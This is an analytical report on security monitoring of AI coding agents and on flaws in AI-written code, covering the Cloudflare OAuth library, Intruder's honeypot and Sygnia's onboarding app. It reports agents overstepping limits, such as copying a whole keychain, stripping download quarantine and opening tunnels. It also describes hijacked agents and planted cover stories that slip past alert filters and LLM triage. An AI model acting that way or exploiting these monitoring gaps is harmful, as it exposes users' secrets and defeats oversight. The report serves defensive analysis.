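Fishbein regards agents running with a permission-bypass flag as the main risk among the 4,200 exposures. In every sample Intezer examined, the developer was doing legitimate work. But if the agent came across malicious code during that work, nobody would get the chance to refuse a command. Fishbein points to a publicly documented supply-chain attack in which the attacker's code ran freely for this reason.

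The same launches were also the largest source of false positives. For instance, Codex started with `--yolo` set off a rule against ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades people to paste a harmful command into their own computer. Fishbein lists this under noise. Yet only 37% of the ClickFix alerts counted as benign, by far the lowest share for any rule, which the post attributes to the overlap with the bypass flag. A harmless session with the flag can apparently end up in either category, so the split between 5.8% and 94.1% depends a good deal on how Intezer chose to label such sessions.

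The 4,200 alerts also don't show how many developers are exposed. Someone who starts every session with `--yolo` may generate hundreds of alerts, while someone who does so on a machine where no rule happens to match will generate none. The figure does show that the practice is common enough to matter.

Alerts are poorly suited to the flag because it is an ongoing condition rather than an event. Fishbein recommends actively searching for it. A list of machines with the flag in a launch command would be short and easy to act on, and the security team could ask each developer whether the agent runs in a disposable container. The Hacker News suggests disabling the mode through managed settings if it causes the unwanted alerts.

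Other exposures happened only once. At one company, an AI code editor started PowerShell, which used `ngrok` to open a tunnel from the machine to the public internet, much as happened on Elastic's Mac. At another, an agent that needed one access token wrote the entire macOS keychain, including every password, to a temporary file. Nobody had attacked either company, but anyone who found the tunnel or the file could have used it.

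### Ignoring whatever a signed agent starts

The simplest filter closes every alert whose process descends from a coding agent with a valid vendor signature. In the best case for this filter, such agents produced all the noise and all the exposures in Intezer's collection. The filter would then remove 72,900 of the 73,000 alerts and leave those for the 15 real attacks open, because the attacks Fishbein describes arrived by email. This result is nearly perfect if judged only by known attacks.

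The filter is perfect only because the collection contains no hijacked agent. If an agent follows an attacker's instruction, everything it does still descends from the signed program, so the filter hides the whole attack. The signature identifies the company that made the harness, not whoever gave the instruction. The filter would have hidden the malware that Field Effect caught a Cursor agent downloading. It would also have hidden a case that Elastic found on another Mac, where Claude Code ran with its permission checks bypassed. Claude Code downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection, tried to remove the mark that makes macOS check downloaded files, tried to re-sign the program, and tested whether it could write to a file that the shell reads at every start. Elastic does not call this an attack, but an analyst should see it.

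The filter would also hide all 4,200 exposures, including the tunnel and the copied keychain. It would not reduce noise from agents without a vendor. Canale and Soulis note that an agent can be a script of a few dozen lines that nobody ever installed.

Labeling an alert to show that an agent started the process is useful, as long as analysts don't close the alert for that reason. Huntress's *Codex Red* describes a Linux machine that at least two groups of attackers had broken into. The user noticed the fans running loudly and asked Codex why. The cause was a hidden program mining cryptocurrency for an attacker. Codex suggested slowing down the processor, which quieted the fans but left the miner running. Later that day the user installed Huntress's EDR software, which also raised alerts about Codex. A command that checked whether the user's own web application was responding set off one of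 them, because attackers look for local services in the same way.

Over the following weeks, the attackers stole passwords and keys while the user kept asking Codex to inspect and clean the system. Codex's session and chat logs helped Huntress's analysts separate the attackers' commands from similar ones run by Codex on the same machine. The simple filter, which hides processes descended from Codex, would have worked rather well here because the attackers' commands would have stayed visible. But the analysts also needed the Codex records to understand what had already changed on the machine, such as the fact that somebody had killed one copy of the miner.

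The February 2026 version of an Elastic detection rule assigns critical severity and a risk score of 99 to any alert from Elastic's endpoint product if a coding agent is among the ancestors of the process. Elastic explains that such activity can be a sign of planted instructions or a compromised add-on. That is true, but if a company's alerts resemble Intezer's, the rule will move thousands of harmless ones to the top of the list, and the severity label will no longer help analysts find the dangerous ones.

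### Ranking events by their effect

A better filter ranks events by what the action did, with those that read a credential store, install something that starts automatically, open a tunnel or launch an agent without permission checks near the top. It then uses the rest of the session to move them up or down. Elastic recommended much the same after its Mac case, favoring the context of a session over the reputation of a single address. Its product already records each child process of an agent, even a routine `git status`, but treats these records as background until secrets, tunnels or persistence turn up.

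The Hacker News makes a similar distinction in discussing the Sophos data. A company can narrow its execution rules for known agents, using the parent process, the project or temporary folder, or the reputation of the download site. It should leave the credential rules unchanged, because decrypting a browser's passwords is no safer when an agent does it.

Applied to actions from these cases, the two filters give different results:

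| Action | Ignore signed agents | Rank by effect, with session context |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs `git status` | Hidden | Background only |
| Codex tries to download Python from python.org with `certutil` | Hidden | Low, because the site is well known |
| GStack decrypts browser credentials | Hidden | High until someone confirms the purpose |
| Agent copies the whole keychain to a file | Hidden | High |
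| Code editor opens an `ngrok` tunnel | Hidden | High |
| Hijacked agent sends source code to an approved service | Hidden | Low, so probably missed |
| Phishing email with an AI company's name | Visible | Outside the filter |

Ranking alerts by effect requires rules that distinguish between similar actions. Claude Code, for example, reads its own login token from the macOS keychain, which Elastic notes is documented, expected behaviour. A rule that flags every keychain read by an agent would fire on this constantly, but a rule that separates reading one named entry from copying every entry would allow it and still detect copying of the whole keychain. In Sophos's data, however, credential access was the largest group of blocked actions, and the examples were mostly harmless or ambiguous. A team that ranks by effect can also expect browser automation near the top of its list until it has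 approved particular tools, such as GStack, for particular developers.

How burdensome such a list is depends on what the team is looking for. Assume, purely for illustration, that the ranking selects 90% of the attacks, 90% of the exposures and 1% of the noise in Intezer's counts:

- attacks: 0.9 × 15 ≈ 14
- exposures: 0.9 × 4,200 = 3,780
- noise: 0.01 × 68,700 ≈ 690

The analysts would receive about 4,480 alerts instead of 73,000. If they count only real attacks as hits, about 0.3% of the alerts are worth their time, and they will soon stop reading the list. The share rises to about 85% if they also count exposures, such as tunnels and copied keychains. A team will find the list useful if it has decided in advance to act on these exposures.

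The ranking hides attacks that have no conspicuous effect. A hijacked agent could commit source code and push it to a server the company uses every day. Fishbein points out that employees who paste documents into a chatbot, or connect one to their work account, also leave little trace on the endpoint. Flaws in the code an agent writes are similarly hard to spot there. For example, an agent can write a password-reset link with the wrong address without touching a credential store or opening a tunnel.

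Even a good ranking of alerts will put some real incidents near the bottom. According to Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you*, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents, and nearly 2% of those on endpoints, began with an alert labelled low-severity or informational. Intezer's business is investigating the alerts that people have no time for, so it has an interest in this figure, which covers incidents in general rather than those involving coding agents. Still, the figure suggests that a team should at least check a random sample of the alerts its filter ranks lowest.

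Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, which limits what they can reach and separates their actions from the user's. This isolation could make the ranking easier, but EDR software on the host captures less of what happens inside, so the company would need to collect records there as well.

### Attacks that nobody counted

Neither vendor can tell from its data how many attacks it missed. Sophos used one week of data from its own Windows customers and calls the result a first, short look. Its analysts examined the hits it gives as examples, but sometimes could not determine what had happened. For example, when Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, Sophos had the script's name but not its contents. Intezer's data comes from customers who chose automated triage, and Intezer labeled the alerts itself. Any attack it mistook for developer work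 would be counted among the 68,700 noise alerts.

To measure missed attacks, researchers need to know where the attacks are before anyone sorts the alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used recorded data from a staged four-day attack on a company network. They replayed the recording through a SIEM and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts to language models that could search the logs. The researchers did not tell the models that 225 of the alerts belonged to the attack. Many of the others were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that company. Most of the AI-related alerts in Intezer's review were also benign triggers.

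The researchers tried five common ways of organising the model's work, and each missed at least 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). A typical error was treating an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless. When searches returned nothing, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The researchers' own design, in which a second model challenges the proposed decision and a third judges it, missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

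An attack may still be caught when some of its alerts are missed, because one attack can cause many alerts and an analyst may need only one of them. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web server scanning, so the test provides little evidence about theft from a developer's laptop.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a language model that sorted security alerts in a simulated company. The model removed about 90% of the false positives it saw, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks it was shown. It missed more attacks when the attacker wrote a cover story into a log field. This matters for any filter that uses session context, because a hijacked agent's session contains text that the attacker supplied. A planted README that describes a password export as a "routine backup" may lead the agent to run the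 export and the alert-sorting model to dismiss the resulting alert.

Neither experiment tested Intezer's product or used alerts from coding agents. If Intezer's triage missed attacks at the rate in Canale's simulation, there would have been roughly 22 to 27 attacks, of which it confirmed 15. Real attacks would still make up less than 0.04% of the AI-related alerts, so the finding that nearly all of these alerts are noise is fairly safe. The conclusion that no organisation's own agent carried out an attack is much weaker, since a single missed case would disprove it. A vendor could test it by planting hijacked agent sessions among the ordinary sessions of consenting customers and counting how many its triage closes.

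## Three applications with a flaw in the design

An agent that writes an insecure feature usually does nothing that endpoint software would flag. Cloudflare, Intruder and an unnamed client of the security firm Sygnia each had AI write software that worked but accepted a value it should have checked. The value was a web address at Cloudflare, a visitor's network address at Intruder, and an applicant's identifier at Sygnia's client.

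### Cloudflare's login library

Cloudflare's customers can run small programs on its network of servers. In early 2025, Cloudflare engineer Kenton Varda used Claude to write `workers-oauth-provider`, a library for these programs. OAuth is a standard that lets an application act for a user without knowing the user's password. The library implements the side that asks the user for permission and then grants access. According to Cloudflare, it handles all the tokens automatically and passes the logged-in user's details to the customer's program. One use is in MCP servers, since the MCP specification requires OAuth.

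Suppose that a developer wants a coding agent to read support tickets through an MCP server built with this library:

1. The harness (the "client" in OAuth) opens the server's permission page in the developer's browser. The link contains the client's ID and a redirect URI, which is the address the browser should return to afterwards.
2. The developer logs in and agrees. The server sends the browser to the redirect URI and attaches a one-time code.
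3. The client sends this code to the server and receives an access token, which it includes in its later requests.

Varda considered this a good task for AI because the standard is well known and the specification is clear. Willison (2025) quotes his estimate that the work took a few days instead of weeks or even months. In the original README, quoted at length in a Hacker News thread that gregorywegory submitted, Varda denied that he had "vibe coded" the library, or let AI write it with little review. He wrote that security experts had checked every line against the relevant standards.

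Cloudflare disclosed two vulnerabilities in the library at the end of April 2025. The first, CVE-2025-4143, concerns the redirect URI. Each client registers its permitted addresses in advance, and the server must check the address in a request against that list. According to *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an advisory in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, the library made this check in step 3 but not in step 1. An attacker could therefore create a link containing a genuine client's ID and the attacker's own address. If a malicious web page sent a victim's browser to that link, the server could send the victim's code to the attacker, who could then impersonate the victim.

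The attack works only if the application automatically approves a client that the user has approved before. The library leaves that choice to the application, and many applications approve such clients automatically. Cloudflare rated the severity 6.0 out of 10 (medium), according to NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

The comparison in step 3 comes too late, because the attacker already has the code by then. The attacker also writes the request in step 3 and can presumably put a permitted address in it. The late check may even have made the library look safer than it was, since a reviewer who searched it for a check of the redirect URI would have found one.

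CVE-2025-4144 concerns PKCE, an extra protection against stolen codes. The client generates a random secret for each login and sends a hash of it in step 1. It sends the secret itself in step 3, and the server checks that the two match. Someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it without the secret. The library included this check, but an attacker could make the server skip it, according to OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025). The advisory calls this a downgrade attack but doesn't explain the details. In the usual version, the attacker removes the hash from the first request, and the server treats the client as an older one that doesn't use PKCE.

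Cloudflare fixed both flaws in version 0.0.5. The fix for the redirect URI was small. Miggo, whose site analyses published vulnerabilities, describes a new check in the function `parseAuthRequest` and a new test to confirm that an invalid redirect URI is refused. MITRE's official entries for the two vulnerabilities, *Missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025) and *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025), both list the source of discovery as unknown.

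### Model, prompt or reviewers

In the advisory for the first flaw, the library's author takes the blame. He knew the requirement well and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but forgot to make sure the code included the check. By OWASP's distinction, the flaw is an implementation defect, since the design he had in mind was sound. But the published library accepted an address from outside without checking it, and nobody could have told from the code that he had meant to check it.

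The repository is unusually good evidence of who decided what, because the commit messages contain many of the prompts. In one series of prompts, the engineer asked for user data to be encrypted so that only someone with a valid access token could decrypt it. Claude's code derived the decryption key from a hash of the token. But the library already used that hash as the token's ID and stored it next to the encrypted data, so anyone who stole a copy of the database could have decrypted everything. The engineer noticed, explained the problem and asked for a different derivation. Claude then chose a deliberately slow method meant for weak passwords, and the engineer replaced that too, because long, random tokens don't need it.

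The history allows similar conclusions about several other choices:

| Choice | Origin | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the token used as both its ID and the source of the key | Claude, although the prompt stated the requirement | Engineer noticed and had it changed |
| "Backup" copy of the encryption key stored with the data | Claude | Engineer noticed and had it removed |
| Headers that let any website call the server | Engineers | Kept |
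| An outdated login method that OAuth 2.1 drops | Apparently a suggestion by Claude when the engineer asked how to support a type of client | Kept, behind a setting |
| Token IDs that are slightly less random than they should be | Apparently Claude, in the first commit | Missed at first, though probably not exploitable |

The review clearly failed for CVE-2025-4143, since the check was missing even though experts had supposedly compared every line of the library with the standard. The advisory doesn't establish whether the model or the prompt was also at fault. The phrase "Forgot to make sure" could mean that the prompt left out the requirement or that the model ignored it. An investigator could check by reading the prompt stored with the commit that introduced `parseAuthRequest`. The advisory for CVE-2025-4144 gives no cause. The need for PKCE wasn't overlooked, because the code included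 it, but the advisory doesn't identify who or what wrote the faulty condition or explain why the review missed it.

The commit history also leaves the review unclear. On the first day, one developer made 21 commits directly to the main branch, and the repository has no record of anyone reviewing them. Engineers may have reviewed them later or elsewhere, so this doesn't disprove the README, but the prompts are much better documented than the review.

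Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* argues that fast code generation is mentally taxing for experts, because they have to understand code in detail even though the next prompt may change it significantly. Ory sells products in the same field and has an interest in discouraging companies from writing their own login software. Its explanation is still plausible for the redirect URI, where an expert who knew the rule lost track of whether the code followed it.

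### Intruder's honeypot

Intruder sells software that scans its customers' systems for vulnerabilities. To learn how attackers exploit new ones, it runs honeypots, which are decoy servers that look vulnerable and record what attackers send. Pizzey's *AI Vibe Coding*, which Intruder published in December 2025, explains that the company could not find an open-source honeypot that met its needs, so it had AI write one. The program had to imitate any web application and save suspicious requests in folders named after the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet.

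The generated code worked roughly like this:

```
address = the address in the X-Forwarded-For or X-Real-IP header
if neither header is present:
    address = the address the connection comes from
save the request in the folder logs/<address>
```

This is a common way to find a visitor's address. Many websites receive requests through a proxy, a server that passes them on. Every connection then comes from the proxy's address, so the proxy writes the visitor's address into one of these headers. The method is safe if the website accepts the headers only from its own proxy. Otherwise, visitors can write anything in them. The Host header in the password-reset example causes the same kind of problem.

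Intruder's program accepted the headers from anyone. After a few weeks, the staff noticed folders with names that were clearly not IP addresses. An attacker had put an attack string into a header, and the program had used it as a folder name. Pizzey reports no major harm, and Intruder had installed the honeypot on servers it expected attackers to break into. But the attacker had gained some control over the program. If the program had used the address in another way, attackers might have been able to read files on the server or make it send requests on their behalf.

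The attacker's string revealed the flaw because it was clearly not an IP address. If the attacker had used a false but well-formed address, the folder would have looked normal, and Intruder would have filed the request under the wrong sender.

Before Intruder used the code, an experienced penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses) looked at it briefly and missed the problem, even though a comment in the code explained what it did with the headers. Pizzey attributes this to automation complacency, an aviation term for the loss of vigilance in people who monitor an automated system. That may be right, but the code was also a prototype for a server that Intruder expected attackers to compromise, and many people would have been less careful with such code even if a person had written it.

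The folder names came from the running honeypot. A log of the AI's coding session would have contained the edit and the comment, but probably no sign of a problem. The prompt would be the most useful record, but Pizzey doesn't publish it. If someone wrote "the server will run behind our proxy", the code was a reasonable start that lacked one condition. If nobody mentioned a proxy, the AI assumed something about Intruder's network that it could have asked about.

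### Sygnia's onboarding application

Sygnia, which investigates break-ins and tests companies' security, announced in a July 2026 press release that it had found a critical flaw in an unnamed financial institution's application, which was developed largely with Claude. Tarre (2026), in *Sygnia finds AI onboarding flaw exposing client data*, puts the institution's client assets at two billion dollars. In the same press release, Sygnia launched a group of AI security services, including penetration tests of the kind that found the flaw. The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath* warns that nobody can independently verify the findings and that no other company has reported the case. The case is therefore weak evidence that such flaws are common, but readers can check how the flaw works.

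New customers used the application to submit identity documents, payment details and Social Security numbers. Some stopped halfway and returned later, before they had an account or a password. To let them continue, Claude had the application issue a temporary access token to anyone who provided the applicant's GUID (globally unique identifier), a long string that labels the applicant's record in the database.

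Sygnia's description corresponds to something like this:

```
function restore_access(applicant_id):
    if this visitor has made too many requests: refuse
    if no applicant has this applicant_id: refuse
    token = new random token for applicant_id, valid for 30 minutes
    write to audit log: "token issued for " + applicant_id
    return token
```

Suppose that Ben has somehow obtained Anna's GUID and sends it to this function.

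- The rate limit stops visitors who try many GUIDs, but Ben needs only one request.
- The second check confirms that Anna exists, which is true.
- The random token is impossible to guess, but Ben doesn't need to guess it because the function gives it to him.
- The token expires after 30 minutes, which is plenty of time to copy Anna's record. Ben can also request another one.
- The audit log contains the line "token issued for", followed by Anna's GUID. If Anna had returned herself, the line would be the same.

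According to The Next Web, the real application also had a function to detect suspicious activity. A single valid request would probably not have triggered it.

Each measure works, and a reviewer could tick them all off a checklist, but the function never requires visitors to prove that they are the applicant. In Sygnia's words, "the controls were wrapped around the wrong trust decision". The token would also have given Ben the details of Anna's co-applicants, who may never have used the application.

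The flaw is less obvious because a GUID, like a good password, is hard to guess. The common random type has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so nobody will find one by trial and error. But developers don't treat identifiers as secrets. Identifiers often appear in web addresses, log files, support emails and data sent between parts of an application, which makes them unsafe to use as passwords. Neither Sygnia's press release nor the two news reports explain how an attacker would obtain another applicant's GUID, and the severity of the flaw depends a good deal on that.

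Sygnia found the flaw by having a language model read parts of the code and look for problems with trust boundaries and business logic. The model pointed directly to the way the application issued tokens. According to Tarre, Sygnia believes such a first review now takes minutes instead of hours or days. Sygnia concedes that an attacker with a stolen copy of the code could do the same. The published accounts don't give the number of false alarms. The result suggests that a model can recognise this flaw when someone asks about trust boundaries, even if a model introduced it in another session while working on a different request.

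### A test with two applicants

Developers mostly test that a feature works for the person it is meant for. Here, such a test would create an applicant called Anna, send her GUID to the function and expect a token. The flawed function passes. A negative test checks that the application refuses something it should not allow:

```
test "an applicant cannot get a token for someone else":
    anna = new applicant with a verified email address
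    ben  = new applicant with a verified email address

    response = ben's browser calls restore_access(anna.id)

    expect response to be a refusal
    expect that no token for anna exists
```

The flawed function fails at the first expectation, because it returns a token to Ben. To pass the test, the developer has to add a line before the one that creates the token:

```
    if the visitor has not proved control of this application: refuse
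```

The proof could be a one-time code that the application sends to the applicant's verified email address. Ben cannot read Anna's email, so he gets no token. The developer still needs the first test, updated to include the code from Anna's email, because a function that refuses everyone would also pass the negative test.

Similar tests would have caught the redirect URI and the honeypot's header:

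| Software | Test of normal use | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's library | A client with a registered redirect URI receives a code | A request with an unregistered redirect URI is refused |
| Intruder's honeypot | The program saves a request under the visitor's address | A visitor who puts a false address in the header is still saved under the real one |
| Sygnia's client | Anna can continue her own application | Ben cannot continue Anna's |

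All three negative tests are short. Cloudflare had tests, which Claude helped write. The library would have failed any test that sent an unregistered redirect URI and expected a refusal, so those tests cannot have included one. An agent can easily write such a test once someone has stated what the software must refuse.

### Why scanners pass such code

Pizzey's team ran two static analysis tools, Semgrep OSS and Gosec, on the honeypot's code. Neither reported the flaw, although Semgrep found other possible problems. Sygnia also says in its press release that static analysis has difficulty detecting such flaws, but it doesn't report scanning the application.

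A typical scanner rule describes code that is nearly always wrong, such as a password written into a program or a database query assembled from a visitor's input. The scanner can find this code without any information about the program's purpose. But the safety of reading the `X-Forwarded-For` header depends on whether a proxy stands in front of the server, which is often recorded in a different file or not written down at all.

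Some scanners use taint analysis, which is better suited to this case. The scanner marks data from outside the program, follows it through the code and raises a warning if it reaches a sensitive place, such as the name of a folder. Pizzey thinks a taint analysis rule could have flagged the honeypot. He says the hard part is deciding automatically whether the program has made the data safe by comparing it with a list of permitted values. A scanner that ignores these comparisons will also warn about safe programs, while one that accepts any comparison will miss programs that use the wrong list.

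Taint analysis would help less with Sygnia's case. The GUID comes from outside and reaches a database query, but the query can handle it safely, and Ben sends a valid identifier that contains no dangerous text. The fault is a missing line of code, as with a reset token that never expires, and a scanner can report the omission only if someone has specified that the line should exist.

A company can do this for its own code. For example, it could write a rule requiring every function that creates an applicant token to call `verify_applicant` first. This would catch the next developer or agent who forgets the call. But someone has to recognise the requirement before writing the rule, and the scanner checks only that the call is present. If `verify_applicant` itself accepts a GUID as proof, the code will pass.

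### A missing requirement in a session log

The following invented log shows how an agent might have written the function for Sygnia's client. It contains the full text of each step, so it is more detailed than most companies' exports.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Add temporary access tokens so applicants can continue later |
| File reads | The applicant table, the existing web routes and the settings |
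| Plan | Random tokens, 30-minute expiry, rate limit, audit log, tests |
| Edit | New function `restore_access` |
| Edit | Six tests |
| Command | `npm test`, all passed |
| Command | `git commit` |

This log is accurate, and a hash chain or a second record from the operating system would only confirm that. But no step shows the agent deciding that a GUID is sufficient proof of identity, because neither the developer nor the model mentioned the question. An alert on this session would have to detect that omission.

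The logs are more informative when somebody notices the problem. The Cloudflare commits describe the flaw in the encryption key clearly because the engineer objected to it in a prompt. Pizzey gives another example. Intruder used Google's Gemini to write sets of permissions for its Amazon cloud account. The first set did what the task required, but it also let any user who had it take over the entire account, and Gemini gave no warning. When Intruder's staff pointed this out, Gemini's reply confirmed the flaw but included another vulnerable version. It took four rounds to get a safe one. A log of that session would show the requirement, the objection and each failed attempt, but if the staff hadn't noticed the flaw, it would show only a request and an apparently successful answer.

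Even without an objection, several traces can help an investigator:

- **The prompt** shows which requirements the developer stated. If it says that applicants must prove their identity, the agent failed to follow an instruction. If it doesn't, the agent filled a gap. Earlier prompts and standing project instructions count too, since the requirement may be there.
- **The plan** shows which security measures the agent considered. In the invented log, all of them concern what happens when or after the application issues a token. A reviewer could have noticed this before the agent wrote any code.
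- **The files read** show what information the agent had. If a document on identity checks was in the repository and the agent never opened it, the company has a different problem than if the agent read it and ignored it. A file read is only weak evidence that the agent used the contents, however.
- **The tests** show which situations the agent or the developer thought about. Six tests in which every applicant uses their own GUID suggest that nobody considered a second person. Finding this out requires the content of the tests, because the log entry "all passed" looks the same either way.
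- **Comments in the code** sometimes state an assumption, as in Intruder's honeypot. A comment such as "use the forwarded address if there is one" should make a reviewer ask who can set that address.

The exported logs leave out most of the model's reasoning, so a reviewer can't tell from these traces whether the model considered the missing requirement and rejected it or never considered it. The difference hardly matters for repairing the application, but it matters more to a company that wants to prevent the next flaw. A clearer prompt may help with a requirement the model overlooked, but not with one it misjudged.

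An investigator has to bring the missing requirement to the log from somewhere else, such as a standard, a company policy or knowledge of similar attacks. A practical method is to list what the feature must guarantee and then look for each item in the records. For the invented session, the result might be:

| Requirement | Prompt | Plan | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens expire | Yes ("temporary") | Yes | Yes | Yes |
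| The server limits repeated requests | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The visitor proves that they are the applicant | No | No | No | No |

The last row describes the flaw. Someone who built the table from the log alone would include only the first two rows and would conclude that the feature's only problem was one missing test.

The OAuth standard lists the requirements for Cloudflare's library, so a reviewer can look for a check and a test for every "must". No public standard defines how a particular bank should recognise an applicant who has no account yet, so the developers of that application had to write the requirement themselves.

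### Sygnia's advice on labels and prompts

Sygnia advises against banning AI tools, because employees would then use them through personal accounts that the company can't see. It recommends that developers mark any pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) that AI wrote or substantially modified, and name the tool. It also recommends that they flag changes that affect authentication, payments, data exports or regulated client information.

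Labeling changes to authentication is probably more useful than labeling AI involvement. In a company where agents write most of the code, an AI label will be on nearly every change, and reviewers will stop noticing it. Far fewer changes affect authentication, and those deserve a careful review whoever wrote them. If a company later finds that one session produced a flawed token function, it can also use labels to find other authentication changes made with the same tool. But a label doesn't add the missing requirement. Cloudflare's library lacked the check even though the company announced Claude's role in the README and published the prompts.

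Sygnia's advice on prompts deals with the requirement itself. According to The Next Web, it considers "temporary access tokens for applicants" an incomplete instruction. A safer prompt would also state that:

- applicant identifiers are not secrets;
- the application must have independent proof that the visitor controls the application before it issues a token;
- negative tests must show that one applicant cannot obtain access for another.

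Intruder could have specified that the honeypot receives connections directly from the internet, that visitors control every header, and that a test must send a false address. A developer can specify this without knowing how to write the code, but needs to know what an attacker might try. The person who typed the original prompt may not have had that knowledge.

Stating the requirement also doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet it. Cloudflare's engineer told Claude that only someone with a valid token should be able to decrypt the data, and the first version broke that rule. The test, third on Sygnia's list, is therefore the most valuable item. An agent can overlook a sentence in a prompt, or lose it when the harness summarises a long conversation, but a test in the repository runs again after every later change. A reviewer should still read the test. If Ben's request in the test contains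 a GUID that doesn't exist, the server will refuse it because there is no such record, and the test will pass even if anyone who has Anna's identifier can still open her record.

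## Experiments on why agents choose insecure designs

In an experiment, researchers can give an agent the same task many times, change one condition and compare the code it writes. Nobody can rerun the work at Cloudflare, Intruder or Sygnia's client this way to find out whether a clearer prompt or safer surrounding code would have prevented the flaw. Recent experiments have looked at two suspected causes: insecure code that the agent copies from the repository, and security requirements missing from the prompt. The evidence for copying is stronger because it comes from a controlled comparison.

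### The same task beside secure and insecure code

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the similar existing code was. They did this in two settings.

In the backend setting, the agent had to write the server side of a new web application in a repository that already contained up to five finished ones. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. One application, TemplateForge, stores text templates and can import a template from a file on the server. Its description includes the import feature but doesn't specify which files must stay off limits. A safe version rejects paths that lead outside an allowed folder, because users could otherwise read the server's private files.

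The new application doesn't need the neighbouring ones, but the agent can read them as examples. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of each neighbour by adding or removing small patches, and they also ran every task with no neighbours. Automated tests then checked that the new application worked and ran prewritten exploits against it, such as a file path leading out of the allowed folder.

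The other setting used five real open-source projects in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers chose 20 places where someone had fixed an error that made the program read or write outside the memory set aside for some data. At each place, they removed the code and asked the agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the danger. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one copy of the repository and lacked it in the other. The researchers tested the result by building the project and giving it an input known to trigger the original error.

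They also checked that their changes to the similar code did not affect this test. In both copies, the old flawed code failed on the input and the official fix did not.

One of the 20 tasks concerns OpenSC, software for smart cards. The missing code has to add two bytes to a path stored in a fixed-size buffer. If the path is already too long, the program writes past the end of the buffer. OpenSC has a similar function for another card type, MyEID. In the secure copy, that function first checks the length with `if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)` and stops if there is no room.

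The paper's appendix contains two sessions in which Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on this task. The agent read the MyEID function both times and reused it almost word for word. Its code included the length check when it read the secure copy but not when it read the insecure one, and the program then crashed on the test input.

In both transcripts, the agent told the user that it was applying the MyEID code. An investigator who finds such a message knows where the flaw probably came from and where else to fix it.

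### Percentage points and percentages

The study's main measure is the share of implementations that are both correct and secure:

share = implementations that work and withstand every security test ÷ all implementations

The gap between contexts is the share beside secure code minus the share beside insecure code. In the C/C++ setting, each agent attempted 20 tasks five times, which gives 100 implementations for each version of the repository. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 91 of these were correct and secure beside secure code, but only 42 beside insecure code:

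91% − 42% = 49 percentage points

In relative terms, the share fell by more than half (49 ÷ 91 ≈ 54%). The paper reports the difference as "49.0%", but this and its other differences are in percentage points. For example, the headline reduction of 3.4% in backend work would lower a share of 50% to 46.6%, not 48.3%.

The backend results are given in percentage points, compared with the same tasks without neighbours. Some values were calculated by subtracting published ones.

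| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 (from Z.ai) | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The average effect of 3.4 points is small. Each agent produced 288 implementations per condition, so the drop for Opus 5 is six implementations and could be chance. The 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is harder to explain by chance, and all three agents moved in the expected direction both times. Increasing the number of neighbours from one to five also strengthened both effects in runs where the prompt included an instruction to follow the existing style.

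For the C and C++ tasks, Sun and colleagues added two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026. Across the five models, the gap ranged from 25.0 to 49.0 points and averaged 35.4. These tasks require the surrounding project, so the models could not be tested without similar code. The average gap therefore combines the harm from bad examples with the benefit from good ones, in unknown proportions.

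The researchers suggest that the C/C++ gap is larger because the agent has to read the surrounding code to do the task. Their selection of tasks probably also matters. Of 804 known flaws that could be fixed within a single function, only 253 had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project, and the 20 tasks come from that group. The 35.4-point difference therefore applies to work where the repository contains closely similar code to copy, and a company should not expect the same effect in all its code.

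A low share can also mean that the code doesn't work, since the measure combines correctness and security. In the backend setting, a separate count of successful attacks helps rule this out. Attacks of a given type succeeded more often when the neighbours had that weakness, most clearly for badly protected passwords, access to files outside the allowed folder, and scripts injected into web pages. Neighbours with weaknesses that could not occur in the new application had only small and inconsistent effects. The agents therefore seem to copy particular patterns that fit the task, rather than become careless in general after reading bad code.

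For C and C++, the only test of correctness was whether the project compiled. An agent could pass with code that compiles and avoids the crash but does the wrong thing, so the true shares may be lower than the published ones.

### Follow the style, or take care

Developers often want an agent's code to match the rest of the project. Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt asks for this, and they also tried two kinds of warning. The C/C++ gaps across the five models were:

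| Added to the prompt | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the repository's structure and code style | 39 to 55 |
| A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general reminder about security | 11 to 32 |

For GLM 5.3 in the backend setting, the request to follow the style doubled the harm from insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. The request doesn't mention security, and a developer who types it is probably thinking of file names and indentation. It also increased the benefit from secure neighbouring code, so it helps in a repository that is already secure.

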